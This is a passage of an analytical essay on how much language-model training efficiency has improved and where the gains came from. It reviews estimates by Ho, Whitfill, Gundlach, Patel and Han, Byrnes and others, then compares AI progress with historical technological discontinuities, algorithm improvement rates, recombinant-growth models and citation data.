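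## Measured gains in training efficiency and their sources

Frieder attributed one puzzle-solving system's strong performance to many complementary choices. To see whether language models in general improved the same way, researchers have estimated how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen, then tried to trace the reduction to particular methods.

### How researchers estimate the trend

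The most widely quoted estimate is that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues calculated this figure by fitting a trend to published results and extending it over those nine years, rather than measuring it directly. Some later papers attach the figure to 2012–2023, the years the underlying data cover.

Their data came from 231 models that various teams had tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted equations of the form

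L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β,

where L is the loss, N and D are the numbers of parameters and word-pieces, as before, and t is the publication date in years. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods stretch each parameter and each word-piece, so that a later model behaves as if it were larger and had read more. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

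In this equation, g and h are constants, so the fitted curve has to be smooth. It can show how much progress there was on average, but not whether the progress came in steps. It also can't separate better algorithms from better text, because both reduce the amount of text a model needs. Ho and colleagues add that no two models in their data differ in efficiency by a factor of 22,000, or even 10,000.

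The measured efficiency gain can depend heavily on the chosen target. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports halving times ranging from 7.7 months for models that get 60% of images right to 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for models that get 88% right.

A more basic objection is that the equation treats all laboratories as having the same methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A laboratory with better methods may decide that it needs less data. If that is common, the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also use the most data, the errors are reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, where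 true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% in one case and 16.5% in the other.

Whitfill suspects that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the rate of progress, a first-pass correction divides the rate by about nine. Gains compound, so the total would fall from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. A total of 3 is also hard to reconcile with controlled experiments, which find larger gains even between very small models.

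Anson Ho, a lead author on the original study, calls the objection potentially devastating in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The error bars on the review's estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some estimates come from drawing a line through a handful of models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the studies in the review, had too few models at different scales to test whether gains depend on scale.

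Ho's own best guess is a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This includes gains from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. The review leaves little doubt that progress was fast, but these data are too noisy to show where the progress came from.

### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Whitfill recommends experiments, in which the researcher assigns the methods, so a laboratory's choices can't bias the result. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

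| Modern choice | Alternative | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary markers of word position | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, the response curve of the units | GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09× |
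| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05× |

Each of these changes cuts the required compute by less than half, and together they save less than their separate gains would suggest. If the gains multiplied, going from an LSTM to the modern transformer would reduce compute by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33.

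Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the modern car was designed for a different engine. Removing one part from a finished system therefore exaggerates what that part contributed to progress. The exact shortfall is uncertain, though. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four later changes saved a factor of 2.7, much closer to the prediction, and the full path saved a factor of only 5.9.

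For recombination, this matches the result from AlphaGo's two networks: joining the parts brought no bonus beyond their separate gains.

Small components also can't account for the headline figure of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the measured 7.9 by estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each word-piece, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into word-pieces. The product is about 76, and the headline figure is 290 times that.

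### Gains that grow with compute

Those experiments all used one small scale. Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and plotted the reducible loss (the loss minus an irreducible 1.9) against training compute. On these curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the target used in the component tests, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and one can calculate how its gain should grow.

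Suppose the reducible loss is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. By definition, the new method matches the old one's result at compute C while using only C/f(C), where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. So

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f(C))^(−β).

Solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain rises with compute as long as both power laws hold.

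The fitted values were a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these, f(C) is about 0.00024 × C^0.28, so the gain almost doubles with each tenfold increase in C. (The rounded values give gains of 6.8 and 25 at the two targets instead of 7.9 and 29, an early sign of how sensitive the calculation is.)

Suppose a laboratory switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and never improves its methods again. Its training budget grows tenfold every two years. The table uses the formula to compare each transformer with the LSTM that would have reached the same loss.

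| Year | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss, C | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 2020 | 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 2022 | 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 2024 | 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

The laboratory's methods did not improve, as a comparison with the 2018 transformer would show, but a comparison with the LSTM would show efficiency gains of 56% a year for six years. Gundlach and colleagues find the same dependence on the baseline in real designs. A series of progressively larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

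The other scale-dependent improvement they identify was a better way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text, rather than a new component. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended putting most of any budget increase into model size. In 2022 a DeepMind team, whose demonstration model was called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Later work traced the Kaplan team's error to its use of small models, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

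For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan formula used by Gundlach and colleagues gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion word-pieces, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion word-pieces. By their equation, switching to the Chinchilla formula saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the saving is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The error in the Kaplan formula probably lasted two years because it wasted little compute while models were small and testing for it required many large training runs.

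Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical 2023 budget for a notable model. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule cuts compute by a factor of 352. Rebalancing cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they count by 2.6. The total is about 3,360, which still falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Because these factors multiply, it is sensible to divide the gain by logarithms. On that basis, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, the switch and rebalancing, together account for 88%.

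### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope becomes a very large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so their 88% share is less sensitive to the slope than the total of 3,360.

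The slope itself could be wrong because nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and a similar effort might have improved the LSTM's curve. Plain gradient descent, for example, looked much worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Some independent evidence supports a large gain. A 2020 comparison found that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent design on an English-to-French translation test. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is reasonably close, at a 77-fold gain over the LSTM at 2017 budgets. Another group found that transformers also have a steeper curve than LSTMs in speech modelling. The transformer's advantage was therefore likely already large in 2017. These results are much weaker evidence of its size at 2023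 budgets, where nobody has trained a competitive LSTM.

The estimate may also understate the role of scale. It assumes a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The studies disagree about the amount, but if either is right, scale-dependent improvements account for more than 88%.

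*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that methods would barely have improved if training budgets had stayed small. Researchers may have found methods that help at large scale because growing budgets led them to look for such methods. With a fixed budget, they would have had more reason to look for ways to use small training runs well. The historical record can't settle this, since budgets did grow. The answer matters for whether limited computing power would hold back automated AI research.

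### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, so they could not test whether most of the improvement came from better training text, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge can name few recent algorithmic changes with a very large effect. The main ones are reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check and an intermediate stage of training on selected material, and both depend on good data. Millidge considers the effects of changes such as new normalisation steps or a better optimiser tiny compared with those of better text.

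Spending on data fits this view. Epoch AI reports that the training-data supplier Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another sign. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train, excluding the compute used for the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, which is different from improving the best models.

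The most direct test is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a published collection of text. They used the recipes to train models on different collections, varying one while holding the other fixed, and scored the models on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picked useful pages from a much larger part of the web.

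At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 relative to the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these factors is 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the component ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect.

This is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small transformers on these tests. It is compatible with the 88% credited to scale-dependent changes because the two studies compare different things. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, so their experiment excludes the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues scored models by how well they predict a fixed collection of ordinary web text. Training on more educational pages may improve that score only a little while greatly improving results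 on a test of knowledge.

Patel and Han think the main value of better recipes was to make large training runs possible at all, by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't detect. They also expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre pages. Forethought cites a paper that finds that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could well reverse at the scale of the leading models.

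### Byrnes's accounting and the nanochat check

In February 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to reconcile these findings in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes agrees that the transformer was a very large improvement and that Chinchilla corrected a real mistake. Apart from those, Byrnes estimates that better core learning methods have improved training efficiency by at most a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Within that total, mixture-of-experts designs account for perhaps a factor of 3 and several smaller changes together account for a factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not examine.

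Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some innovations let models handle much longer texts, which is important but hard to express as a reduction in compute. Engineers also optimize programs for particular chips. This can make a program 20 times faster than a careless first version, but the gain is limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Better data is another category, as are changes such as reasoning, which let a model do new things rather than the same things with less compute.

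As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how that 600-fold fall in cost might break down:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better core learning methods | 5 |
| Faster programs for the same chips | 2.5 |
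| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

The factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to reach the known total, so the table shows only that such a breakdown is possible. Factors of 10 for learning methods and 4 for data would also give 600. The total is still useful evidence, because the two large scale-dependent changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, can explain little of the fall. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the correction makes little difference at its modest scale. That leaves a factor of around 100 for many smaller improvements in software and data.

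Cunningham and colleagues report a similar figure, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, and credit all of it to algorithmic progress. Training time also falls when programs use chips more fully, so this is a broader measure than FLOP. But it is based on loss, which should benefit less than test scores do from educational text, so the result is some evidence against the view that data explains nearly all the gains.

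In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes even faster improvement. He says that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Most are around 1.2-fold, some are about 2-fold, and very occasionally one is about 10-fold. Amodei guessed that the total had reached about 4-fold a year. Eight 1.2-fold improvements a year would be enough for that.

Byrnes doubts the figure, since even a somewhat slower rate implies a gain of more than 3,000-fold in seven years of work on transformers, and suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, buys more of them, and finds that the larger cluster is only 40% busy. If its engineers get the cluster back to 60%, it does 1.5 times as much computation. But an outsider who has already counted all the new chips as extra compute should not count that gain again as better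 methods.

The objection is reasonable, but Byrnes has never trained a large language model, as he admits in the essay, and Amodei can see results that companies keep secret. The leading laboratories probably know more than published recipes and datasets show. Amodei's description at least agrees with the nanochat figures about the usual size of an improvement. It also allows for large improvements, and a single 10-fold multiplier increases efficiency more than twelve 1.2-fold multipliers combined.

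### Post-training

Almost all of these estimates cover only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, although much of the progress since 2024 has come after that stage. The main measurement of this later progress covers the first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, a 2025 analysis found that they improved scores on science and mathematics tests by about as much as 10 times more training compute would have. At the 8.4-month halving time, that equals a little over two years of progress. The models also used much more compute for each answer, so part of the gain came from a change in where developers use compute.

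Nobody has a reliable trend for post-training, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. The review for Epoch AI observes that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 while training compute hardly grew. An old method that depends on scale can't produce such gains, so better data and post-training are the likelier causes.

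Post-training may also produce more sudden gains than any other kind of improvement. As R1 showed, reinforcement learning on checkable answers works only once a model can already solve some of the problems, so the gain would be close to zero below a certain scale and could be large above it. Forethought thinks these methods probably improve strongly with scale, but no one has measured this relationship the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

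### Large steps and smooth curves

Training efficiency has improved through one very large step, the transformer, and many smaller ones. Which contributed more depends mostly on the starting point. The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain measured from the LSTM. Since GPT-2, most of the gain seems to have come from better data and many modest software changes, with reasoning as the clearest recent exception.

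The size of the transformer's gain is also less settled than the earlier estimate of two years of progress suggests. That estimate came from the 7.2-fold gain reported by Ho and colleagues, who assumed that the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale. A 77-fold gain would equal 4.4 years of progress at the same halving time, or 12.5 years if methods had been halving the compute needed only every two years before 2017. But the 77-fold figure compares the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. By 2017 its competitors already used attention. The transformer's 23-fold saving over the best of them in German translation equals 3.2 years at the faster trend and nine at the slower one.

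Even a step of that size need not cause a jump in the performance of the best models. Much of the transformer's gain came only with larger budgets. Budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so that part of the gain arrived steadily and looked like the result of many successive new ideas. The usual statistical fits smooth the record further because they assume a constant rate. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, the only pronounced speed-up among the dates they tried was at 2017, and that estimate was noisy.

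The later gains were more predictable than the step itself. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters, in three days on eight graphics chips of a type that went on sale in 2017. A laboratory could have run much the same test soon after the transformer appeared. It would then have had good reason to expect the advantage to grow, though only by assuming that the curves would stay straight for another five orders of magnitude.

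## Evidence from other technologies, patents and papers

The record of training efficiency covers little more than a decade in one field, which is too short to show how unusual a step like the transformer is. Other technologies have much longer records. Economists have also used patents and papers to study what happens when inventors combine existing ideas.

### A search for sudden progress

The largest collection of sudden advances is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. It contains 21 case studies and follows 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years early it came.

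The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. These came from only 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Many of the jumps are unremarkable because the earlier record was too sparse or erratic to predict the next value. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them. The last column of the table comes from the study's dataset, in which AI Impacts scored each jump from 0 to 5 for how much it resulted from a fundamentally new approach.

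| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | New approach (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 1 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 1.5 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 5 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 1 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 | 1 |
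| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 130 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 6,800 | 5 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 520 | 4 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | 2 |

Like the chess ratings, the ImageNet errors that AI Impacts examined had no jump of even ten years.

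### New approaches and foresight

Most of the jumps did not need a new principle. Sixty-nine of the 88 have a score below 2, including nearly all the records for ships, bridges and buildings. In many of these cases, someone wanted an unusually large object and could pay for it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. It never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

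However, new approaches are much more common among the largest jumps. Four of the six events with a score of 4 or 5 are in the table, compared with only six of the other 57. This is some evidence that a new principle makes a very large jump more likely, although the numbers are small and the researchers probably knew how large each jump was when they scored it.

A technology can score highly even if it developed gradually. The aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 was a modified wartime bomber. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then aeroplanes were far faster than ships, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once. The same thing happened with missiles. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the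 Atlantic, and the record for aircraft was 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a huge margin.

The same thing could happen in AI when a method depends on another ability reaching a minimum level, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did. Someone who tracked that ability would get some warning of the jump. Grace makes this point about missiles, arguing that anyone who had plotted the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes together could have seen that rockets would soon overtake aeroplanes.

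AI Impacts' dataset is much less useful for learning whether people foresaw the jumps. It has several columns on anticipation, but only one seems to be in use. That column apparently records whether AI Impacts, or the person who suggested the case, expected to find a jump. The researchers marked five of the 88 jumps as expected and ten as unexpected, and left the rest blank or marked them unknown.

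Most of the ten events in Grace's histories were public projects with a stated aim. Between 1857 and 1866, companies tried five times to lay an Atlantic cable, and the *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for the first flight. People knew what success would look like but could not tell when it would come.

Two cases are closer to the sudden insight that some forecasters expect in AI. By the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums to build them, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The other case involves superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found one at around that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics,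 and a year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin. The superconductor discovery is the only one of the ten that was both a real surprise and, as far as one can tell, possible without a huge project. Such events can happen, but one example among 63 events suggests that they are uncommon.

Experts often disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and that scepticism and misunderstanding delayed penicillin by about ten years. If AI is similar, disagreement about the next large advance is little evidence that the advance is far away.

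Korzekwa also found that first versions are usually poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Rapid improvement often follows. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but every six months for over fifteen years after the laser arrived. The transformer fits this pattern fairly well, since its first gains in translation were modest and later ones were much larger. However, Korzekwa collected these patterns informally and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

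Grace's figures support the link between jumps and faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. The superconducting record, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the main effect of a jump may be the faster progress that follows, as with AlexNet.

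### Why a third of trends is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a clear jump of more than a century's progress. AI Impacts studied these trends because it suspected they contained jumps, so the 32% is not the chance that a new technology will have one. According to Discover, the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 trends contain a very large jump. If people suggest 12 of those 20 and 26 of the other 980, then 32% of the 38 trends in the sample contain a very large jump, but the true rate is 2%. It's impossible to tell from the sample alone how strong the selection was, so AI Impacts treats its own figure as a loose upper bound.

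The choice of measure also affects the number of jumps. The 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A designer can make one feature jump by sacrificing everything else, but it is much harder to make overall value jump this way. A sudden rise on one AI benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a general advance than it looks.

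In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities seemed big, so 24% of the 50 technologies had a big one.

These were quick judgements, and a comparison with AI Impacts' work suggests that they overcounted discontinuities. Of the eight technologies that were also in the AI Impacts study, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly having big discontinuities, but the more careful study confirmed only three. After allowing for this kind of error, Sempere estimates that about 10% of technologies have a large and clear discontinuity at some point, with a chance of about 1% a year for those that do. For AI, Sempere raised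 the 10% to 30% based on forecasting experience, and admits to having no principled method for the change.

These estimates are higher than AI Impacts once expected. It had called such jumps rare after confirming about five, but Grace writes that the longer search made them look more common, though still not very common. AI Impacts is not convinced by the arguments that AI is especially prone to jumps, but it does not rule out the possibility.

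A bigger difficulty in applying any of these rates to AI is that they measure jumps in years of earlier progress, and when progress is fast, even a very large gain equals only a few years. At the 8.4-month halving time for language models, a ten-year jump requires a single 20,000-fold gain, and a hundred-year jump requires a gain of about 10⁴³. A hundredfold gain would equal less than five years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it, even though it would let a laboratory do with $10 million of computing what costs its rivals $1 billion. Gains large enough to disrupt the field might therefore not be rare, even if ten-year jumps are.

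### How algorithms improve

Ships and bridges differ greatly from software, so records of algorithms may be a better guide. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. Textbook writers chose these problems for their importance rather than for sudden progress, so this sample is less biased than AI Impacts'.

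Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case work grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms. By that standard, the average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, but those improvements could be enormous. For example, the table shows roughly how many steps each successive algorithm needs to find the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum in a list of a million numbers.

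| Date | How the work grows with list length n | Steps for a million numbers | Gain over the previous algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | – |
| By 1979 | n² | 10¹² | 1,000,000× |
| By 1979 | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000× |
| 1982 | n | 10⁶ | 20× |

Progress on this problem lasted about five years and then stopped, because any method must at least read the whole list.

Around half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Some had already reached a mathematical limit, and others may have received little attention. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose work grew much more slowly with problem size. For problems with a thousand items, 18% of families improved faster than computer hardware did, compared with 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion.

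Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of hardware with the large but infrequent steps of algorithms. This supports the view that a single idea can have a very large effect. Their estimates also give a rough idea of how long the wait for such a step might be. In an average year between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm whose work grew as n² had a 0.5% chance of being replaced by one whose work grew as n.

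The comparison with AI is limited because the study covers only exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the right answer. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and their designers care about the quality of the results as well as the number of steps. Sherry and Thompson also exclude methods that spread the same work over many processors. The transformer's main advantage over the LSTM came from this kind of parallel processing, so the study would have excluded part of the most important recent step in AI.

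Large steps in single algorithms can also add up to smooth progress in a system that uses many of them. If a program spends 5% of its time on sorting, making the sorting a million times faster speeds up the whole program by only about 5%. A sudden gain in AI would need a big improvement in something that takes up most of the work, such as how the network learns.

### Why combinations do not cause explosive growth

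The number of possible recombinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. A set of n techniques forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 techniques give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. If each successful pair becomes a new technique that can be combined with others, progress seems bound to accelerate.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built an economic model on this idea and compared invention to how a research station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. His main conclusion was that growth ultimately depends on how many potential ideas people can develop into usable ones, because they will have far more than they can process.

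As a simplified example, suppose a field starts with 100 techniques and can test 1,000 pairs a year, 1% of which give a useful new technique.

| Year | Techniques | Possible pairs | Tested pairs | Untested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 4,950 |
| 5 | 150 | 11,175 | 5,000 | 6,175 |
| 10 | 200 | 19,900 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 20 | 300 | 44,850 | 20,000 | 24,850 |

The number of untested pairs keeps growing, but the field still gains ten techniques every year. It can speed up only by testing more pairs or by choosing better ones. Many methods combine more than two techniques, so the real number of possible combinations is much larger. A hundred techniques give 161,700 groups of three.

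Testing can be especially expensive in AI, because a single small run understates the gain from any method that helps more at larger scale, as the transformer did. In Weitzman's terms, AI systems that run experiments themselves would matter even if their ideas were no better than people's, because they would relax the limit on testing.

Progress might stay steady even if researchers could test every combination of techniques. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) considers a case where the number of combinations grows very quickly but very good ones are extremely rare. Suppose each extra point of quality makes a combination about 2.7 times rarer. Ten techniques can form 1,024 sets, and the best has an expected quality of about 7.5. Twenty techniques can form over a million sets, but the best has an expected quality of only about 14.4. The number of sets grows about a thousandfold while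 the expected best slightly less than doubles, and each added technique raises that expected best by about the same amount.

That result depends on how rare the best combinations are. If instead a few combinations are far better than all the others, a search could find nothing remarkable for years and then make a very large gain. The argument about sudden progress therefore depends partly on how quality is distributed, and patents and papers provide some evidence about this.

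### Unfamiliar combinations in patents and papers

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, studied why the results of invention are so unpredictable. Fleming compared patented inventions made from familiar parts with those that used new parts or new combinations, and measured their usefulness by how often later patents cited them. Unfamiliar parts and combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness.

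An example with made-up numbers shows how much variation matters. Suppose inventions from familiar combinations have an average value of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and those from unfamiliar combinations have an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a normal distribution, about 0.003% of the familiar ones and 1.4% of the unfamiliar ones have a value above 30. A company that needs a dependable improvement should choose familiar combinations, while someone hoping for a breakthrough should choose unfamiliar ones and expect most of them to fail.

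Fleming's finding explains the mixed record of ideas from neuroscience reasonably well. Most AI engineers know these ideas less well than their usual tools, so we would expect many disappointments and an occasional large success. The convolutional network was a large success, while the two-speed hierarchy of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model was closer to a disappointment. The finding fits the transformer less well, because machine translation researchers already knew its main parts.

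Patent data can't supply the success rate missing from the case histories, because inventors rarely patent complete failures. The real average for unfamiliar combinations is therefore probably even lower than Fleming's data imply.

A study of scientific papers suggests that a mixture of common and unusual combinations works best. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and three colleagues examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers and compared how often each pair of journals was cited together with how often this would happen by chance. Papers that drew mainly on very common pairs but also included a few unusual ones were the most successful. About 9% of them were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, nearly twice the average rate.

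AlphaGo looks like a good example of recombination, since it added networks from image recognition to an established kind of game search. But novelty can also come from leaving something out, as with the transformer and R1-Zero. An omission does not create an unusual pair of references, so a method that looks for such pairs could rate such a paper as entirely conventional.

### Is AI research unusually lumpy?

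The economist Robin Hanson has used citations to argue against sudden progress in AI. He calls progress lumpy if it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. If AI research were unusually lumpy, one team might make a large advance and move far ahead of everyone else. But most of the value of innovation in other fields comes from many small improvements, and Hanson sees no sign that AI is different.

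The argument rests on the finding that citation counts, divided by the average for a paper's field and year, follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines. Hanson reasoned in 2018 that a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. He predicted that recent machine learning research would look much like other research in this respect, but he did not measure its citations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that academic progress is not lumpy in any field by this measure.

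Citation counts are roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.1, which is close to what studies of citations find, the top 1% of papers get about 11% of all citations. The best of 10,000 papers would get about 38 times the average, but less than half a percent of the total. If citations measured progress accurately, a single paper would hardly ever matter much to a whole field.

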